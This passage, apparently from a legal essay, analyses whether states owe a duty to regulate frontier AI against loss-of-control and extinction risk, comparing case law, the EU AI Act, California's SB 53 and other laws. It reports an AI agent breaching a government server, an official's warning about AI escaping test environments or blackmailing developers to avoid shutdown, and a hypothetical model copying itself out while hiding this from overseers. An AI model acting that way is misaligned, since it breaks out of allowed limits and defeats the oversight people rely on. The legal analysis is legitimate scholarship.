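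The Court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. It thought it was "more questionable" whether the Swiss failings threatened life seriously enough to engage the right to life, and left that open. But it said that a state's duties under the two rights are very similar, and took its formula on licensing and supervising dangerous activities from the right-to-life cases. A state would therefore probably have to do much the same under either right. Article 8 is easier to rely on for climate change than for AI, because it covers health and quality of life, which heatwaves were already affecting. A dangerous AI system may affect nobody's health until it is too late. *KlimaSeniorinnen* is therefore better evidence of what a duty to regulate AI would require than of whether that duty exists.

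### Assessment before approval

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*. Norway had granted ten licences in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea, without assessing the emissions from burning whatever the companies found. The Court said that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity, it must assess the effects in good time and in good faith, using the best available science. It still found no violation, because a company that discovered oil would need a separate approval to produce any, and Norway could assess the emissions then.

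This supports regulating AI in stages, but only if each assessment happens before the danger it covers arises. Exploration burns hardly any of the oil, so Norway lost little by waiting. A frontier model might escape while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and the agent in the Medicare breach was an internal one. A government that made its only assessment just before public release could be too late.

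Under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the authorities must carry out appropriate studies in advance, but they may decide without complete data on every aspect of the matter. This partly answers developers who may object that nobody can assess a model before it exists. For a training run, the authorities could start with an estimate based on earlier models and the planned computing power, then require tests at set points and revise the estimate.

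The *MOX Plant* case shows what a court may order while a danger is still in dispute. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the authorisation of a British nuclear facility. The tribunal did not think the situation was urgent enough to do so, because another tribunal would soon hear the full case and Britain had promised not to increase shipments of radioactive material in the meantime. Ireland had not proved that the plant was dangerous, but the tribunal still ordered Britain to cooperate with Ireland over the risks.

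### A checklist for host states

The list below is for a state that hosts frontier developers. It assumes that the duty exists and rates how well the law supports each measure.

1. Assess the risk before training and before release. The law supports this firmly, as *Pulp Mills* and *Greenpeace Nordic* show. That the assessment must come before training is an inference from where the danger could begin, though a fairly safe one.
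2. Require a licence or some other authorisation. This is arguable. The European formula and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles both call for it, but neither is binding on the United States, and judges leave governments a choice of means. A state might comply by making developers give notice of large training runs, so that it could object.
3. Make developers report serious incidents. This is also arguable. A state must warn other countries of a danger it knows about, as Albania should have done in *Corfu Channel*, and it can't warn anyone about an escaped agent if the developer keeps quiet. But no court has yet derived a company's duty to report from the state's duty to warn.
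4. Verify the developers' claims independently. The law arguably requires a government to do more than take a company's word, because supervision means little otherwise. Government inspectors would be enough. There is hardly any support for a duty to use outside evaluators.
5. Have the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Support for this is firm, since the International Court of Justice counts enforcement and control over private operators as part of due diligence. When a state must use the power is a harder question.
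6. Provide remedies. The law firmly requires an investigation and an effective remedy when people have died or suffered other violations of their rights. It hardly supports compensating anyone for exposure to a small chance of extinction, so this item matters mainly for lesser accidents.
7. Cooperate with other host states. A duty to exchange information and negotiate in good faith is arguable, because the courts have recognised it for the environment but not for AI. A duty to reach an agreement has hardly any support.

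None of this would be a disproportionate burden, since a host state has only a handful of frontier developers to supervise. Most states host no such developers and would owe little beyond cooperation, unless they supply something the developers need, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them.

Practice is moving fastest on verification. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI and finds that all of them treat independent oversight as essential. In one, from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to help gain time for security measures and stronger oversight. In another, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, sets out minimum conditions for credible evaluation and calls for them to be standardised and enforced. These letters are not law, but a government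 that ignored a widely accepted testing method would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### What UN human rights officials say states owe

The UN human rights office published a report on due diligence for AI (A/HRC/62/33) on 18 June 2026. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca explains that the report treats due diligence as a legal obligation of states, rooted in *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*, and not only as a management tool for companies. The obligation begins when a state knows or ought to know of a risk, and a state cannot plead ignorance of risks that scientists have documented.

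The OHCHR report covers much of what a state would have to do. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists impact assessments, independent audits, supervisory authorities with powers to investigate and enforce, remedies and cross-border cooperation. States must regulate developers as well as the organisations that use AI. However, the report mainly addresses discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions about matters such as welfare and migration. Its reasoning about foreseeable risks could extend to loss of control, a risk scientists have also documented. But they disagree about how likely loss of control is, whereas biased systems already exist.

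The UN human rights office also goes further than the courts on precaution. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office recommends that states avoid or prohibit using AI in high-risk settings, such as policing and the military, where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks. García Salamanca thinks this effectively makes states prove that a system is safe. This burden is reasonable when a police force buys a system, because the state can choose to do without it. It is much harder to justify as existing law for a private company's research, because the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*.

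Türk dealt with extinction more directly in his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety and said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off (detailed in Raja (2026), *UN*). Due diligence requires less than a guarantee, because it obliges states only to make a reasonable effort.

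A week later Türk published an open letter, reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wrote that the few states hosting leading companies "have a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked these states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and make human rights due diligence mandatory.

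The phrase "particular obligation" goes further than Türk's speech did, but it has a sound basis if states owe a duty at all, because due diligence requires more of a state that has more control over the danger. He was therefore probably describing how a general duty applies to certain countries, rather than a new duty. His letter cannot create a duty, because a High Commissioner speaks for the UN human rights office, not for the states that made the treaties. A High Commissioner also has less authority to interpret the Covenant than the Human Rights Committee does.

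### Whether the duty could require a halt

In September 2026 a larger demand came from outside the UN, in a call for a global moratorium on frontier AI reported in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Existing law gives this demand little support. No single state can impose a worldwide moratorium, so the most each could owe is to negotiate one in good faith. Judges are also reluctant to choose a government's policy for it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court said it was not its job to determine exactly what a state should have done. Neither Ireland nor the campaigners in *Greenpeace Nordic* got a project stopped.

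The argument for stopping one particular training run can be much stronger. Suppose tests halfway through a run show a model trying to copy itself to outside servers and hiding this from its overseers, and the developer can neither explain the behaviour nor prevent it. A pause would delay the developer and cost it some money. If a government could order a pause but let the run continue, it would find it hard to claim that it had made a reasonable effort. The German constitutional court's reasoning about the Large Hadron Collider also supports this conclusion.

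A state's duty is less clear when no test has raised an alarm but nobody has a proven safeguard for the next generation of models. Supporters of a moratorium could argue that stopping development is then the only reasonable measure left. The European Court of Human Rights says that the extent of a state's duty depends partly on how far the risk can be mitigated. This makes the duty less demanding for mudslides, which governments cannot prevent, but not for AI, because people can avoid the danger by not building the system.

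That argument is logically sound, but a court would have to accept that the danger is likely enough to outweigh the benefits of going ahead, and that only a halt would reduce it sufficiently. The evidence does not yet show either. Containment and monitoring probably reduce the risk somewhat, and judges tend to accept partial measures that a government has chosen in good faith. One can therefore argue that a state must stop a training run that shows specific signs of danger, but there is hardly any support for a duty to stop all frontier development. Good evidence that safeguards were failing as models improved would strengthen the case for that broader duty.

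### Whether competition is an excuse

The United States and China could each respond to much of this by pointing to the other. The Dutch government tried a similar defence in *Urgenda*, a case about its climate policy, arguing that the Netherlands produced only a tiny share of the world's emissions and could not solve the problem alone. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court said that each country is responsible for its own part and that no reduction is negligible, because otherwise every state could avoid its responsibility by pointing to the others.

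The European Court of Human Rights also rejected what it called the "drop in the ocean" argument in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. A claimant need only show that reasonable measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that they would have prevented the harm. The Court relied partly on the climate treaties, which give each state a share of the work, and AI has no such treaty. But it also relied on the general rule that each state is responsible for its own conduct when several contribute to the same harm, and that rule applies to AI.

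Climate change and AI extinction risk are less similar in their facts than in the law that applies to them. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to global warming, so a Dutch reduction helps even if other countries do nothing. Extinction risk works like this only if each developer is a separate source of danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing extinction. The combined risk is about 4.9%, and rules that made one developer completely safe would reduce it to about 3.9%. But if the developers are racing, a halt in one country may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

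A state's duty to regulate remains whatever its rivals do, though their conduct affects which measures are reasonable. Risk assessments, incident reports and better containment make a state's own developers safer without much reducing their lead, so the reasoning in *Urgenda* applies to these measures quite well. It applies poorly to a unilateral halt, because that might have no real prospect of changing the outcome.

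A government that relies on the race should also have to show that there is one and that restraint would make it worse. Earlier in the *Urgenda* litigation, the Dutch government warned of "carbon leakage", in which businesses move polluting activities abroad. The appeal court dismissed the point because the government had not substantiated it. Some evidence suggests that an AI race is not inevitable. Global Issues reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 arguing that companies should pace their development to allow time for safeguards, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. This weakens the claim that one American company must hurry because the others will, but it is little evidence of what Chinese companies would do.

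### Proposals for an international body

If competition makes a halt in one country useless, states need a way to restrain themselves together. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) also call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has already governed.

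China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) develops that idea into a treaty-based body to harmonise safety standards, receive incident reports and monitor compliance. States would begin with a general convention and add binding protocols as they reached agreement, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took years to negotiate and its members often deadlock. A separate facility would evaluate frontier models. The proposal also borrows a rule from civil aviation that requires a country to notify the others when it departs from an international standard. This modest requirement has helped to produce wide compliance in aviation.

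No existing duty requires the United States or China to create such an organisation. But joining one would be a good way to cooperate, and its inspectors could verify claims that neither country would accept on the other's word. It would also make competition a weaker excuse, since each government would know more about whether the other was holding back. The proposal has a large gap because it covers only civil AI and leaves military systems to separate treaties. A defence ministry could train a frontier model outside the organisation's rules, although the ban on arbitrary killing and the duty of prevention would still apply to the ministry.

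## Whether existing AI law leaves a gap

States would have less need for a new organisation if their own AI laws already dealt with extinction risk. Druzin and colleagues argued in early 2025 that those laws covered consumer safety, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity, but not extinction. Legislators have since passed several laws on frontier AI, and some mention loss of control.

### The claim in early 2025

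The claim that existing AI law leaves a gap rested mainly on four texts. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk, but does not mention human extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set federal standards for AI developers until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Council of Europe's convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

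None of these texts addressed extinction by name, but Druzin and colleagues understate the scope of two of them. They describe Biden's order as limited to matters such as fraud, disinformation and the labour market. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception. A footnote in their article says the AI Act does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, but Recital 110 in the Act's preamble lists problems of control and models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable models. The preamble creates no duties, but courts use it to interpret the Act's binding articles.

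A body of law can leave a gap in three ways. It may have no rule on the risk, it may have a rule that is voluntary or carries only a trivial penalty, or it may exempt the activities that create the risk. A state with no rule at all is in the weakest legal position, because judges who let governments choose how to address a risk still expect them to choose some measure.

The table shows the main AI laws that could bear on extinction risk in December 2026.

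| Law | Risk it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic" risks, including loss of control | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Military and national security systems, most work before a model reaches the market |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, including from a model that evades control | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and the risks of internal use | $1 million per violation | Lawful federal activity |
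| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Lawful federal activity, academic research |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety risks of models above a computing threshold | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Defence and national security systems |
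| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Mainly illegal content, privacy and discrimination | Security assessment and registration of influential public services | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Anything not offered to the public in China |
| Council of Europe convention | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks | None | National defence, national security, most research |

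### The European Union

The AI Act's most relevant duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include "loss of control over the model", in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

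The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, adds that signatories are expected to do this before a large training run and before a release.

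The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will often require signatories to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This requirement is very close to the "best available technology" version of precaution that Sunstein took from Richard Stewart. The chapter also acknowledges the role of the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking. It is more specific about frontier AI than the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, but it is a voluntary commitment by companies, not states, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

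This rule had little force in its first year because the Commission's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement only on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Commission can now restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine developers, and one with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

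The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, after companies and governments complained that the necessary technical standards were not ready. It did not weaken oversight of frontier developers in the same way. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office is now solely responsible for an AI system when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

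The Act's remaining gap is that its duties are tied to the EU market. It covers companies that place models on that market, wherever the companies are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so it applies to OpenAI and DeepSeek through their products. But it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and a model that a company keeps for its own use may never be placed there. A power to block sales in Europe would therefore be of little use if a system escaped from a Californian laboratory during training.

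### California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder successor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute through one of several listed kinds of conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition therefore covers extinction through loss of control.

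SB 53 does not distinguish between a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of extinction. Under international law, the effort a state must make rises with the possible harm. The Legislature's findings mention due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but no section of the law requires a developer to be more careful when the possible harm is greater.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and what it does in response, but the developer chooses the threshold. A company whose framework tolerates a high risk therefore complies as long as it follows that framework, while a more cautious company can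 be fined for falling short of its own promises. Developers may also learn to train very capable models with fewer operations, so the law might not cover some of the models it was written for. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute, since they would soon be out of date, but a less convincing one against setting any legal limit on the risk a developer may accept.

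California's law covers developers' internal use of their own models better than the EU's does. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. The developer's framework must also deal with models that get around human oversight.

Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare breach, in which its agent broke into an Australian government server. The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the breach hurt nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater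 catastrophic risk, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent did so. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach, the law allows Californian officials to pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments. A state that relied on this law to learn of dangers it must warn other countries about would miss some of the most useful warnings.

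The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators considered in 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself thought created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with a version that has no such ban and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York does, however, require incident reports within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

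Illinois followed in July 2026. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 or, for a company that qualifies after that, 90 days after it qualifies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. That is useful, but a developer with a dangerous model could still pass the audit if its own framework allowed the risk.

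Fines of this size give the largest companies little reason to comply. One million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue at which the heavier duties apply, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The exemption for lawful federal activity may matter more, because it covers the military and intelligence agencies.

### Washington

No federal statute imposes similar duties, and the federal government has put much of its effort into limiting the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions one such effort, an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

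Congress has considered replacing state AI laws with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have subjected OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft went further in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

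International law treats the United States as one state, so California's and New York's laws count towards meeting any duty it has. The Covenant applies to every part of a federal country, and the federal government can't excuse a gap by saying that regulation was up to the states. If Congress replaced the state laws with something like the Senate draft, the United States would probably come closer to meeting a duty to protect life, because no American regulator now has a clear statutory power to block a frontier model on safety grounds. If Congress abolished the state laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the evidence that the country supervises frontier developers.

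### China and South Korea

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Much of the text concerns what a service may tell its users. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a frontier model for its own use outside these rules.

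Chinese officials know that AI might escape human control. A national standards committee warned of this in its AI safety framework, published in September 2024 and updated a year later. But the framework is only guidance. Advocates could cite it to show that China foresees the threat, and critics to show that China has so far chosen not to regulate that threat as forcefully as online speech.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to very large models, those above the implementing decree's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for disobeying is at most 30 million won (about US$20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at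 least the first year.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe's convention requires each party to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, which include the right to life. That wording covers the risk of extinction, but the convention's exemptions exclude much of the relevant activity. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run that might end in loss of control arguably meets this condition, in which case the research exemption would not apply to it.

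The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. A state that has only signed a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, but does not have to carry it out. Even the parties would face no penalty for violating the convention, since they would mainly report to one another at a conference.

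The UN has created institutions to deal with AI but no rules for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both cover only civilian AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against the list of panel members.

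The panel could still matter legally, because the International Court of Justice relied on a comparable scientific body when it set a stringent standard of care for the climate. If the new panel concluded that loss of control was a serious danger, states would find it harder to justify inaction by pointing to disagreement among experts. Inaction would be easier to defend if the panel found the danger remote.

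### How the laws compare with the checklist

A state that hosts frontier developers would probably have to assess risks in advance, supervise developers, learn of serious incidents and be able to intervene. Of these duties, the new laws cover assessment best. Both the EU and California now require developers to examine catastrophic risks before a release. Only the EU's voluntary Code clearly extends this to the decision to begin a large training run.

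None of the laws requires a safety licence for training a frontier model. New York's comes closest, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement. But the statement mostly lists names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The office that receives the statement cannot reject it on the ground that the model is dangerous.

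The EU's rules on incident reports look stronger than the American ones. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU deadline is two days when a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach can therefore be reportable even if nobody has died. The EU also does better on verification, because the AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

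The most important thing missing in the United States is the power to stop a dangerous project. The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public service, but the three American state laws rely on fines after the event. Victims must also rely on ordinary liability law, because New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover penalties.

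Druzin and colleagues therefore overstated the gap in AI law, but an important gap remains. AI law no longer ignores the danger of losing control of AI. The laws in the table still don't mention extinction, but this matters little, because a rule that keeps AI under human control protects against extinction whether or not it uses the word. The more serious problem is that the strictest rules come from the EU, which hosts few frontier developers, while the United States and China leave most decisions about training to the companies. Almost none of these laws cover military AI.

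The new laws also make it harder for the United States to deny that it can foresee the danger. California's legislature found in 2025 that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, unless people develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". That finding is much more specific than the sentence about existential risk in the 2023 White House plan.

### What a gap proves

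If states already have a duty to protect people from frontier AI, a gap in their AI law is evidence that they are breaching it. But the same gap is evidence against a customary duty specific to AI, because it suggests that states do not believe they are bound. An advocate who argues that hardly any state regulates extinction risk will therefore find it difficult to argue that states generally accept a duty to regulate it.

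In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about the use of force, the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule can exist even if states do not follow it perfectly. If a state breaks a recognised rule but defends itself by relying on an exception within that rule, its defence confirms the rule. What governments say about a gap in their AI law therefore matters as much as the gap itself. A government accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it ought to protect its people from AI if it claims to be doing so adequately, but not if it denies having to do anything.

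President Trump has both urged caution about AI and opposed controls on it. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, but added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely and that the United States would lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" which "we have to be very careful in managing", but then rejected regulation that would "control and stifle" it.

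Reports of the Shenzhen speech differ on one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation". A government can reject a world regulator and still license its own companies, so opposing "globalist" regulation is compatible with a duty to regulate at home. Opposing all "robust" regulation is much harder to reconcile with a duty of care that becomes stricter as the danger grows.

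On either version, the speech is a statement of policy. Trump did not claim that international law lets the United States ignore threats to life, and a president's dislike of regulation does not release the country from a treaty it has ratified. The speech does weaken the possible defence that the United States is working on safeguards. Australia avoided a finding that it had violated the right to life in *Billy* partly because it was already building sea walls. The United States would find it harder to make a similar argument if its president has told other governments that he won't allow strong safeguards.

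The speeches could matter more for any future rule of customary law. Trump has now objected to international control of AI twice in front of other governments, which could help the United States claim an exemption as a persistent objector. But the United States would have to show that it was objecting to a legal duty, not just to a proposal it disliked.

Other governments' calls for more regulation do not prove a custom either, because a call for new rules suggests that the existing ones are not enough. At the same General Assembly session, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for rules on AI. António Guterres, who does not speak for any state, asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that leading countries must share information about emerging dangers. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews'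 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Even the laws that have narrowed the gap are weak evidence of customary international law. California's legislature justified SB 53 on grounds of transparency, public trust and the state's lead in AI, and did not suggest that international law required it. The EU adopted the AI Act largely to create a single market with common rules. Such laws count as state practice, but they show little *opinio juris*, the belief that international law requires the practice. The argument from custom would be much stronger if many more countries passed similar laws and described them as part of their duty to protect life.

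For now, the gap weakens an argument from new customary law more than one from the right to life. The United States has already accepted Article 6 of the Covenant and need not accept it again for each new danger. Its failure to regulate may still affect how courts interpret that article, because the parties' later practice can show what they understand a treaty to mean. But that practice must show that the parties agree on the interpretation, and they do not agree about AI. The EU requires frontier developers to reduce the risk of losing control of their models, while the US federal government has tried to stop US states from passing their own AI laws.

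## Who could hold a state to the duty

Courts usually address a breach of duty after it has harmed someone. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a claim, so a claim about it has to succeed beforehand.

### When the breach happens

One general rule could make it impossible to hold a state to the duty before a disaster begins. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on what follows when a state breaks international law, separate from its articles on hazardous activities. Under Article 14(3), a state with a duty to "prevent a given event" breaches it "when the event occurs". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) relied on this rule in its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, holding that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same rule applied to AI, the United States could leave every AI laboratory unsupervised without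 breaching its duty until the disaster had begun.

But the Court said that it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention, because the content of each duty depends on its wording. Article 14(3) largely would not apply to a duty to regulate AI that requires particular conduct. A state that must assess a training run in advance breaches its duty when it lets the run begin without an assessment, whatever the model does later. Uruguay breached its duty to notify Argentina in *Pulp Mills* in the same way. The International Law Commission gives, as an example of a continuing breach, a state that keeps a law in force contrary to a treaty. The breach lasts until the state changes the law, and a failure to pass a required law should likewise continue until the state passes it.

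The 2025 climate opinion supports this approach because it treats a lack of due diligence as a wrongful act in itself. It may also have made a breach easier to establish. In 2007 the Court said that a state was responsible if it had "manifestly failed" to take the measures within its power, and Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads this as excusing every failure that is not manifest. The equivalent sentence in the climate opinion omits the word "manifestly". The difference could matter to the United States, whose state laws on frontier AI might be enough to avoid a manifest failure but not an ordinary one. However, the judges declined to say when a breach of the climate duties begins, because they thought this depended on the facts of each case.

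A government might still argue that training a model is only preparation for a possible breach. In the early 1990s, Czechoslovakia built works to divert the Danube, and the ICJ held that the breach occurred only when it dammed the river, because until then it could have abandoned the works. The comparison supports the government's argument only while somebody can still stop the project, and nobody could if humans lost control of the model during training.

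### Who may complain

Under human rights treaties, complainants normally have to be victims themselves, and the complaints about nuclear weapons failed on this point. *KlimaSeniorinnen* offers a partial way around this requirement. The European Court of Human Rights refused to treat the four individual women in that case as victims but allowed their association to complain because of the special features of climate change. Less than a year later, in *Cannavacciuolo*, it refused to give associations the same standing in a case about toxic waste. An association worried about AI would therefore have to show that extinction risk is more like climate change than toxic waste. It is in one important way, since it threatens everyone and no individual can show that they are in greater danger than others. But the Court could rely on climate treaties and settled science in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and there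 are no equivalents for AI.

States can complain about other states more easily. If an escaped AI agent shut down hospitals in Australia, Australia would be an injured state and could claim compensation. Before any such disaster, no state would be injured, so a claimant would have to rely on an obligation *erga omnes*, a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Any state may invoke the breach of such a duty. The Gambia relied on a related kind of duty, which the parties to the Genocide Convention owe to one another, when it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya. In 2022 the ICJ let the case proceed, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury.

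The ICJ held in the climate opinion that states owe everyone the duty to prevent harm to the climate, because all states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". Frontier AI is not a commons, so an advocate would do better to start from the lives at stake. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the Court derived obligations owed to everyone, or obligations *erga omnes*, partly from "the basic rights of the human person". Its examples included protection from slavery and racial discrimination, but it has never included a duty to regulate a dangerous technology. Still, if states owe everyone any duty of protection, it would be strange to exclude a duty to prevent human extinction.

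A state that has suffered no injury cannot claim compensation for itself. It can ask the Court to order the other state to stop the breach and promise not to repeat it, and it can claim reparation on behalf of the victims. This limit matters little in a case about extinction, because the claimant would want an order requiring the other state to supervise its AI laboratories, and money would be useless after an extinction.

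### When several states and companies contribute

Suppose a Chinese company steals an American model and runs it in a rented data centre in Malaysia, and the model escapes and shuts down hospitals in Kenya. Each government is responsible only for its own failures. The United States may have failed to make the developer guard the model against theft, China may have failed to supervise the company, and Malaysia may not have known what was running in the data centre. Kenya could bring a claim against any one of them without involving the others, as the judges confirmed in the climate opinion. This helps if a court has power over only one of them.

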